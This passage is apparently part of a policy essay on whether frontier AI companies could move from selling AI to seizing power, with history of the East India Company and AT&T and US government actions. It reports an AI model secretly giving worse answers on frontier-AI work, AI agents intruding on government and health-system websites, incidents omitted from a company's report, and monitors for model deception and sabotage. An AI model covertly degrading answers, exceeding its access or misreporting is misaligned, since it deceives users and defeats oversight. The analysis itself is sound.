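Fable 5 came with another restriction, which Anthropic disclosed in a 319-page safety document. If a customer asked for help with building frontier AI, such as designing chips or the systems that train large models, Fable would give a worse answer without telling the customer. Willison (2026) quotes the original text, which says Anthropic might alter the request or adjust the model itself. The company expected this to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but the progress of the few organisations that build frontier AI matters most to Anthropic.

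Researchers were furious, and Anthropic reversed the secret part of the policy within about a day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Fable would now visibly hand such requests to Opus 4.8. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and ready sooner.

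The restriction itself stayed in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) justifies it on the safety grounds that Claude might speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards. The company also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its terms already forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI, and that it did not want to help America's adversaries improve their chips. The ban on building competing AI is an ordinary commercial restriction, while the other two reasons concern danger.

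Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. He thought the frontier would then stand still by definition, though it might still advance if a rival used the model to build a better one. His proposal nonetheless exposes a weakness in Anthropic's argument. If the concern is the overall pace of AI development, limiting Anthropic's own research would address it just as well as limiting its customers' research, yet in June the company restricted only its customers.

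In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski objected less to Anthropic's decision than to its assumption "that the decision was theirs to make". Making the limits visible does not address that objection. Any seller may refuse some business, and Anthropic's customers could still use other companies' models to build AI. But if one company's models became essential for AI research, the same limits would give it power over who could build advanced AI. Konwinski wants universities, governments, donors and companies to fund a shared research centre so that scientists don't need a private company's permission to work on the most advanced AI.

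Of all the companies' recent decisions, this one best fits the third explanation, because the company denied help to customers whose work might compete and tried to do so without their knowledge. But it is very weak evidence of a plan to take control, because it was tiny, the company disclosed it on the day Fable 5 came out, and the secret version ended soon after the launch.

### Model 2

In August 2026, Anthropic revealed a model it called Model 2 in a report on its models' risks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company's staff used it "heavily" for programming, long independent tasks and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios it was one of the exploratory versions the company regularly trains without intending to sell.

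According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index of ability, or about a month of progress. The difference was much larger on a test in which models diagnose research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved.

| Model | Share of research problems diagnosed |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
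| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level that Anthropic thinks could indicate full replacement of its research staff | 85% |

Model 2 was about a third of the way from Mythos 5 to that level. Mowshowitz suggests several acceptable reasons for keeping it private. Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work, or may think releasing it would be too dangerous or too likely to speed up other developers.

By the first three rows of the opening table, Model 2 looks like a case of keeping an advantage, because no customer could use it, the delay had no end date, and Anthropic used it heavily for its own work. But Anthropic may have held it back for practical reasons. Patel pointed out that a launch takes staff time, and that a model only slightly better at most tasks would bring in little extra revenue. Anthropic has since released two new versions of Fable, which may have made Model 2 obsolete.

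Anthropic took some precautions with its own use of its models. It held a short review before staff could use Model 2 widely, and first tried it in places with better controls. AI monitors check part of the work for signs that a model is deceiving its users, sabotaging a task or weakening security, and researchers read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. These monitors mainly protect Anthropic from its models. They would help less against executives who misused an obedient model, because the model would be doing what its users wanted. The company plans to log all critical AI development and look for suspicious behaviour by people as well as by AI, but its own staff would presumably run that system too.

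Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for revealing a good deal that it didn't have to. But the disclosure is ambiguous, because the patent-race models showed that a leader can also gain from publishing its scores, as long as it keeps its methods secret.

### OpenAI slows Astra

Days after Anthropic's report, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, and pausing some other model work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. Altman also said unreleased models were misaligned to various degrees, meaning they acted against their developers' intentions. Anthropic had just said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

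Any of the three explanations could account for slowing a release, but only safety is a good explanation for pausing work on models. A company trying to extend its lead would keep working in private, whereas OpenAI stopped some of its work while its closest competitor continued. OpenAI may not have acted entirely by choice. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. If he is right, employees were still restraining a leading company in 2026.

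OpenAI later announced that Astra had reached the critical level but that it would still release the model broadly, at first limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic did something very similar with Fable and Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic was meanwhile loosening its safeguards after customers complained about refusals. Its new version would block or redirect 85% fewer medical and biological requests. Both companies were preparing to go public, and investors would have wanted to see sales growing.

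### Keeping the best models inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported a debate inside both companies. More than two dozen people told Mills that the companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some staff wanted to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

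A company could sincerely keep its best models internal to protect the public and still gain the advantage that the third explanation describes. Its staff would have the most capable AI in the world, while customers and governments would have something weaker, and the gap would grow if the internal models sped up research. Outsiders could not tell from the policy whether the company was protecting the public or itself.

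Keeping a model away from the public makes sense if the worry is that criminals would use it to attack hospitals. But Mills' sources also worried that the models are difficult or impossible to control, and such a model is dangerous inside the company too. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack. Worry about control is a reason to use the model less or not train it at all, and a company that cited this worry while using the model heavily would deserve suspicion.

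Anthropic made much the same point in its reply to Mills, saying "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It added that it might slow down or hold back even when this cost it money. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company ruled out an internal-only policy in its reply. But Mills reported only a debate, and both companies have continued to release models.

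### Sales and voluntary delays

These companies mostly sell their technology. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 12-fold in a year, and it has repeatedly released better models at lower prices. A company withdrawing from commerce to use its AI privately would look very different. They could still change course later, since sales also pay for the research that might make customers unnecessary.

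Anthropic has begun to delay its own research as well. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two measures that Amodei announced on 30 November. The company will wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve its successors. It has also postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text) by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

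The 14-day wait is most relevant to the third explanation, because it limits the use of a new model where the company would gain most from it. But the wait is short. Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, so even with the wait it could have used Mythos Preview in research for at least six weeks before the public had anything similar. The company also calls the wait an experiment and can end it.

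Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the six weeks is not lost. If Lifland is roughly right, the delay is a modest sacrifice and much less useful than the 14-day wait would be if Anthropic kept to it.

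Anthropic's announced six-week pause in pretraining might not be a sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. Anthropic could settle the matter by showing an outside evaluator its chip schedule from before the announcement.

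Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes forced its decisions.

### Warnings about open models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or stop misuse. This is true, and it matters more as models get better at hacking and biology. But open models also limit what the leading companies can charge, so restricting them would make those companies richer. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics object that safety rules could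 end up protecting the largest firms from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

OpenAI and Anthropic hold slightly different positions. In July, most large technology firms signed a letter urging the US government to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed after a short delay and Anthropic did not, according to The AI Daily Brief. The letter's organisers have their own interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model.

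Anthropic has also asked for rules that would bind it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Anthropic's call for mandatory tests of dangerous abilities and predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI supported a version without those provisions.

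A leading company's willingness to accept the same rules as everyone else is weaker evidence of good faith than it appears, because a fixed cost hurts small firms most. If each round of tests cost $10 million, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on them at its third-quarter pace, while a startup with $20 million would run out of money in a year. A company concerned only with danger should be happy to exempt weaker models or have the government pay for small developers' tests, while a company that wanted protection from competitors would resist both.

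### Competing with customers

AI companies increasingly sell finished products as well as models, which puts them in competition with businesses that build on those models. *Behold Mythos!* criticises Anthropic's limits on developing rival AI by comparing them to a hypothetical Microsoft ban on using Windows to build competing applications. Entering a customer's market is normal commercial behaviour, but it is more worrying when the company keeps a better model for its own products than it will sell to the firms it competes with.

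Drug research shows how hard this can be to judge. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it announced that the model had produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 proteins and that its own staff were investigating them. Fable 5, however, passed most of the public's biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. Outside drug researchers therefore had a less capable model than Anthropic's scientists, unless they were admitted to a small programme for approved users.

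Anthropic had a serious safety reason for this. Mythos-class models were unexpectedly good at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell, a skill useful in gene therapy that might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic later blocked fewer biology requests, which suggests that it didn't want to keep outside researchers away permanently. If it sold its own drugs while refusing approved competitors the same model, safety would be a much less convincing explanation.

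Such conflicts would become common if AI companies kept their frontier models for internal use. Mills writes that some people see this as a solution, with the companies offering outsiders products for business, science and mathematics instead. Businesses that now buy access to a model would face a competitor with a better one that they could not buy. An AI company could come to dominate many markets this way without trying to seize power.

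### What companies would need to disclose

The public record rules out some explanations for these companies' decisions. A shortage of chips did not determine who got Mythos Preview, and a company determined to preserve its advantage would not have released Fable 5 so soon or paused work as OpenAI did. When a company keeps a model to itself indefinitely, as with Model 2, it is much harder to tell whether the motive is safety or advantage. None of these cases shows a company attempting to take control.

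Companies could make the difference easier to see by publishing when they finished training each frontier model, when staff began using it for research, and when customers could buy it. A growing gap between staff use and customer access would be an early warning, particularly if no new danger explained it. Companies could also report how much computing power goes to customers, to AI research and to their own products. Anthropic's internal use is already high while it sells widely, so a single figure isn't very informative, but a sharp change after it withheld a model would be. Companies could also list who applied for restricted models and whom they refused, which would show whether they treated competitors with good security the same as everyone else.

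Some of this information would help rivals or attackers, so companies might show it only to outside reviewers. Anthropic has done this on a small scale. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes private evidence that Anthropic supplied about its February report, including results from internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR also saw five passages that the public version leaves out.

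Anthropic still decides what most readers learn. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Since April, Anthropic has allowed the trust that elects most of its board to request an outside review of its risk reports (Anthropic, 2026). The trust did not request one for the August report, the first to mention Model 2.

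## Companies in history that moved from trade to rule

No AI company has taken control of a country, but the English East India Company, which London merchants founded in 1600 to trade with Asia, came to rule most of India. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), by contrast, remained subject to the US government even though it had a near-monopoly on US telephones and one of the best laboratories in the world.

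### From trading posts to Bengal

For its first 150 years, the East India Company traded from a few coastal settlements, mainly with the permission of Indian rulers. In the late 1680s it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India. The company lost and had to pay the emperor before it could trade freely again.

In 1715 the English East India Company sent an embassy to ask the Mughal emperor for privileges. *The Company-State* (Stern, 2011) describes the 160 wagons that carried the presents and other stores, and the two years the envoys spent waiting for an answer. According to a story that may not be true, the emperor agreed because the embassy's surgeon had cured him of an illness.

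By then the empire was breaking up. After the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, provincial governors and military commanders founded their own states and fought over tax revenue. Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, counts the English and French East India Companies among the four major powers that emerged in southern and western India. From the 1740s the two companies fought each other, often by backing rival claimants to Indian thrones. These wars left the English company with a trained army and experience in deciding who ruled.

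In June 1757, about 3,000 of the East India Company's men under Robert Clive defeated an army of about 50,000 at Plassey in Bengal, one of India's richest provinces. The larger army belonged to the nawab, Bengal's ruler. Roy quotes an Indian historian who called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Most of the nawab's men never fought, because Clive had secretly promised to make one of their commanders, Mir Jafar, the new nawab.

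In 1765, after another war, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company took full control of the province's finances and paid the nawab an allowance. About 30 million people now lived in its territories.

### Why ruling paid better than trading

Suppose the East India Company bought Indian cloth for £1 million and sold it in London for £1.5 million after shipping costs. It would make £500,000 if it bought the cloth with its own money, and £1.5 million if it used Indian taxes. *Measuring Colonial Extraction* (Nogues-Marco, 2021) shows that Parliament explicitly approved this use of taxes. Under the charters of 1793 and 1813, the Company had to spend Indian revenue first on its armed forces, then on interest and administration, and then on goods to send to Britain.

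The Company's taxpayers also had much less choice than its customers, who could buy cloth elsewhere. Farmers in Bengal had to pay the land tax, which supplied more than three-quarters of the Company's Indian revenue in 1787–88.

Roy argues that money mattered more to the Company's success than better weapons. Indian rulers hired European officers and made their own modern cannon, and most of the Company's soldiers were Indian. Bengal yielded about £52 in revenue per square mile in 1795. The lands of the Peshwa, the Company's leading Maratha rival, yielded about £33 in 1800. Indian rulers often paid their commanders with rights over land and taxes, so each war left them with less revenue for the next. The Company paid for a regular army out of taxes and loans, then taxed the land it conquered. Revenue from British India rose from £3 million in 1764 to £8 million in 1800 and £21 million in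 1853.

The Company also gained power by selling protection. In the late 1780s, the northern Indian state of Awadh paid the Company about three-quarters of its revenue for defence. Such payments left states that depended on the Company unable to afford their own armies, and treaties limited how they could use any soldiers they had. A company can thus gain control by selling a service that its customers become unable to replace.

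### Who gained from conquest

The cloth example leaves out the cost of the army, which took 81% of the revenue from the Company's three main territories in 1796–97. The Company's debts grew from 120% of a year's revenue in 1793 to more than 300% in 1809. *From Ledger to Budget*, a study of the Company's accounts, finds that its finances began to deteriorate within a few years after it gained Bengal's taxes. The shareholders therefore gained much less from conquest than one would expect from the revenue figures.

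The Company's agents in India could grow rich. Clive took about £234,000 in presents from Mir Jafar after Plassey, a fortune at the time. The official accounts omit such payments, so nobody knows the total.

The accounting from the opening section shows how an agent and a shareholder could disagree about the same war. Suppose victory would bring the agent ten times the value of his present position, and defeat would leave him with a loss equal to that value. He should fight if the chance of winning is at least 18%. If victory would bring the shareholders only twice the value of peaceful trade, and defeat would leave them with a loss of three times that value, they should want at least an 80% chance. When the chance of winning is between 18% and 80%, the agent has reason to start a war that the shareholders should oppose.

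The directors in London could not easily stop such wars. A despatch took four to six months to reach India, according to Clegg (2016), and could travel only when the winds allowed, so a war could be over before the directors' orders arrived. The Company conquered India even though most of the people formally in charge of it said they didn't want to. The historian P. J. Marshall notes that the directors thought costly wars incompatible with successful trade. Roy adds that for at least thirty years after Plassey, mainstream British politicians also condemned conquest as bad for a trading company.

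Marshall also describes an older view among historians that the Company conquered largely in self-defence, against the French and the disorder that followed the Mughal collapse. Fear of the French helps explain the fighting of the 1740s and 1750s, but it is a poor explanation for later conquests such as Punjab in 1849, long after the French company had ceased to matter.

### Was it ever only a trader?

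Stern argues that the East India Company was a governing body from early on. The usual account is that it was a trading company that became a government after Plassey. In a review of Stern's book, Peers (2012) lists some of the evidence. The Company struck coins, put down a rebellion in Bombay and executed people on the island of St Helena. In 1687 it gave Madras a mayor and twelve aldermen, and its officials there decided who could carry an umbrella.

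If Stern is right, the Company is weaker evidence that an ordinary business can drift into ruling. It had legal authority to govern its settlements and wage war long before it could conquer a province. No AI company has powers like these, and one that wanted them would have to break the law or persuade a government to grant them.

Stern's account does not by itself explain why the Company ruled only a few towns for so long and then most of a subcontinent within another century. The failed war of the 1680s suggests that strong opposition had held it back. The Company was already willing to use force, but it was fighting a functioning empire. By 1757 it faced a divided province whose commanders were willing to make deals. In the terms of the opening section, the chance of success, p, had risen much more than the value of control.

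### How Parliament took over

Parliament brought the Company under control in stages, with the main changes spread over 85 years.

| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Limited dividends and regulated the use of profits and taxes (the Regulating Act and an accompanying act) | Its trade and territory |
| 1784 | Gave a government board control over the Company's rule and revenue in India (the India Act) | Its trade monopoly and the daily work of governing |
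| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India | Its monopoly on trade with China |
| 1833 | Ended the China monopoly and made the Company govern in trust for the Crown | The administration of India and a dividend from Indian taxes |
| 1858 | Transferred the government of India to the Crown after a major rebellion | The dividend, until the Company closed in 1874 |

In 1833 the politician and historian Thomas Macaulay observed that the East India Company had a larger army, more revenue and more subjects than the British government managed directly. It still obeyed Parliament. Its owners, directors and legal charter were all in Britain, where its Indian soldiers could not protect them. It had also relied on the Royal Navy since the seventeenth century to keep its sea routes safe. It kept running short of money, and Nogues-Marco writes that Parliament's interventions between 1767 and 1784 came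 in exchange for financial relief.

Parliament also gave the Company's shareholders little reason to resist. When the Company stopped trading in 1833, Indian taxpayers took on its debts and guaranteed its dividend. This resembles the guarantees in the game-theory section, which make losing less frightening, except that the taxpayers who paid for this one had no say in the bargain.

Supervision did not stop the conquests. The Company's directly ruled territory grew from 378,000 square kilometres in 1765 to 2.5 million by 1859, and it won most of its decisive wars after the India Act. Supervision also did little for the Company's subjects. Nogues-Marco estimates that farm labourers in one northern district lived below subsistence in 1850. Indian incomes had been falling before the Company took over, and historians still argue about how much of the poverty it caused. But Parliament did not answer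 to Indians. In 1858 the British state took over the empire instead of giving it back, which shows that a government can defeat a company's bid for power without returning that power to the people it was taken from.

### AT&T and the 1956 consent decree

In the mid-1950s the Bell System, made up of AT&T and its subsidiaries, owned or controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. It employed 598,000 people and had more assets than any other private company in the world. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) estimates that Bell Labs employed about 1% of all American scientists and engineers in 1950.

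In 1949, the US government sued AT&T, accusing it of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license patents. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies.

The Defense Department intervened on AT&T's side. Bell Labs had helped develop radar in the Second World War, and the Bell System ran a laboratory that developed nuclear weapons. The Secretary of Defense wrote that separating Western Electric from AT&T would harm the nation's vital interests. The Attorney General invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and the company offered to license its patents.

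The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free to almost anyone who applied, and to license later ones at reasonable prices. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications, even though 58% of its patents were mainly useful elsewhere.

AT&T gave up the chance to expand into computers and electronics but kept its telephone monopoly. Investors seem to have liked the bargain, since AT&T's shares rose by about 11% relative to other large companies in early 1954, as a settlement began to look likely. A congressional committee later called the resulting decree "devoid of merit".

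### What opening the patents achieved

Watzinger and colleagues tested whether the decree helped other inventors by counting how often later patents cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and field that had the same number of citations before 1949. Until 1954 other companies cited both groups at about the same rate. From 1955 to 1960 they cited Bell's patents 17% more than they would have without the decree.

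| Who cited Bell's patents | Increase, 1955–1960 |
|---|---|
| All other companies and inventors | 17% |
| Young, small companies and individual inventors | 32% |
| Older or larger companies | 6% |

Four large companies that already had patent agreements with Bell did not increase their citations, which supports the view that the decree caused the rise. The size of the rise is less certain. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, put it at 7%. Watzinger and colleagues also value the additional inventions at up to $5.7 billion, but that figure assumes that none of them would have existed without free access to Bell's patents.

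The increase came almost entirely from outside telecommunications, as Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) confirmed in the published version. Rivals could now copy Bell's telephone equipment, but AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Similarly, forcing an AI company to share its models might do little for competitors if the company still controlled the computing power or customers they needed.

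The government sued again in 1974, and the Defense Department objected again, but this time the case ended with AT&T's break-up in 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* finds that American patenting in telecommunications then rose by 19%. The government had taken 35 years to get roughly what it first asked for. AT&T's importance to national defence delayed the break-up but did not give the company power over the government.

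### The five conditions compared

| Condition | East India Company | AT&T |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all returns | Present: only one power could collect a province's taxes | Present: it had nearly the whole telephone market |
| Technology that replaces people the company depends on | Absent, though taxes reduced its need for buyers | Absent |
| Fear of a rival | Present at first, towards the French | No sign of it |
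| Argument for a pivotal act | Absent | Absent |
| Leaders with aims beyond company profit | Present in another form: agents wanted fortunes of their own | No sign of it |

AT&T had little to gain from political control because it had already secured a monopoly by selling, and regulators allowed it a steady return on its investment. It also had almost no chance of getting political control, because American courts had jurisdiction over all its wires, factories and staff.

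The East India Company met more of the conditions than AT&T did, but the largest difference between the two cases is the strength of the state each company faced. The East India Company conquered weak states thousands of miles from Britain, but it submitted to the much stronger British state, which had chartered it. AT&T never ruled anyone, although it had by far the greater technological lead. An AI company that wanted control might therefore find it easier to dominate a small foreign country than its own, at least while its own government could still seize its data centres.

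These cases show that a company can go from trade to rule, but not how often it happens. The East India Company is famous because it succeeded, while most trading companies never governed anyone. It was not the only one that did, and Whites Writing Whiteness' *The company-state and sovereignty* (2020) suggests studying the Dutch East India Company at the Cape and the British South Africa Company in what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia. Those companies also ruled far from home, so they provide little evidence about whether a company could take over its home country.

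Neither the East India Company nor AT&T had a technology that could do its own research. Discoveries at AT&T's Bell Labs came from people, who could leave and take their knowledge with them. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left in 1956 to start his own company in California. The East India Company also grew slowly compared with what AI might make possible. Its revenue rose sevenfold between 1764 and 1853, or about 2% a year. Parliament could therefore wait until 27 years after Plassey to set up a supervisory board and still bring the company under control. If an AI company's useful research output doubled every month, it would grow sevenfold in less than three months. Research output does not automatically turn into political power, but a government that took even a year to respond could face a very different company.

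## What governments can do to a company that reaches for control

The US government can act against a company much faster than Parliament acted against the East India Company. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take its best public model off the market soon after launch. No AI company was trying to take control, so the government used only mild measures. An attempt would bring in police and prosecutors, and perhaps the army.

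| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Two procurement laws | Courts struck down one designation and upheld the other |
| June | The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, and later returned to selling Fable |
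| June | Officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | None, as it was a request | OpenAI agreed |
| September | President Trump and six companies signed an accord on safety | None, as it is voluntary | The companies check themselves |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its timeline from a court opinion, reports that on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

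Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing. The company challenged each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first in March and struck it down in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. In Washington, an appeals court declined in April to suspend the second, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026), and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

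The judges disagreed about whether an AI company that limits how customers use its product is a security risk. The majority in Washington accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Lin had found no basis to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

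Anthropic's conduct in June made that defence a little harder. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic's plan to secretly make Fable 5 worse at AI development confirmed critics' fear that the company would alter a model to suit its own policy. But Anthropic had disclosed the plan, which applied to people building AI models, not to soldiers.

The case is still open. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

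Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Yet its revenue kept growing, and it still listed its shares in November. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would therefore do little to deter a company that valued control highly.

Hegseth had also tried to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which was much more dangerous to the company. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the Pentagon and run Claude on their chips, so the order could have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Lin blocked it, along with Trump's ban on Claude throughout the government. If a court allowed an order like that, the government could shut down most of an AI company's operations without arresting anyone.

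### Switching off a model

The June directive on Fable 5 required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers.

In the statement quoted by Stratechery, Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen the method find a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers, had apparently reported the method. A supplier can therefore give the government information about a company as well as act as a check on it.

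The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so export controls can restrict work inside a company as well as sales. But it did not stop American employees from using the two models, so a company could have complied fully and continued its research. Stopping that research would require a different order or cutting off the company's electricity.

OpenAI agreed to limit a release without being ordered to. The Information reported in June that Sam Altman had told staff the company would first offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Officials would approve access customer by customer, and Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. After what had just happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request almost as an order.

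The request came soon after Trump created a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that he signed the order on 2 June, 17 months after revoking his predecessor's mandatory rules. According to EY, several developers had already agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models.

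If a company planned to keep its best model for its own staff, it would never have to submit that model for a pre-release review. Officials might therefore miss the model they most needed to know about.

### An accord without an enforcer

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding." The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Amodei, who signed it, called it a start.

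*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish anyone for what they contain. Mark Zuckerberg said the reports would go to each company's board. At Meta and xAI, a founder controls the votes that choose the board, so an auditor who discovered that the founder was preparing to take power would be reporting it to directors who owed their seats to that founder.

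Events that month also cast doubt on how much a government can see. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. Another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, OpenAI published a list of incidents that omitted the case.

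These agents had slipped out of OpenAI's control. A company deliberately preparing an attempt to take control could hide it from the start and would be harder to catch. Officials can see its buildings, electricity use and chip orders, but these look much the same whether the machines are serving customers or doing something else.

### The case for nationalisation

A government could own AI companies instead of watching them so closely. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues against leaving it to a few rich owners. He writes that the public cannot see inside the labs and cannot tell whether their warnings of catastrophe are sincere or a way to raise share prices. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

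Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which regulators would block models that risked killing more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms legal, so Ackerman is unfair to read the bill as permission to kill up to 50 people. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and supports, Amodei says he wants companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care. A better reason to be suspicious of the bill is that Anthropic wrote a rule that would apply to itself.

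Nationalisation would remove the danger of a company taking control by giving the same technology to the state. One reader of Cotra's essay on whether a company could overpower nations thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a corporate takeover. The reader also worried that the executive branch might then decide which models to release and whose values they should follow. State control is a concern partly because, as Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, professional soldiers are likely to object to an unlawful order, but a fully automated drone army might carry it out.

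Much therefore depends on which part of the state would be in charge. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A law could give Congress and the courts a continuing say over a nationalised AI lab. If a president took over a lab in an emergency without such a law, fewer people could refuse him than can now.

The prospect of nationalisation can also make a company more or less likely to attempt control. In the starting case from the opening section, leaders needed a 33% chance of success to make the attempt. If the government promised to seize only companies that tried, and this doubled the loss from failure, the threshold would rise to 43%. But if leaders saw a 50% chance of losing everything without compensation even if they behaved well, the value of continuing to sell (V_S) would halve and the threshold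 would fall to 25%. A government that wants to deter an attempt should seize companies only for misconduct, or pay a fair price for them.

### When the state needs the company

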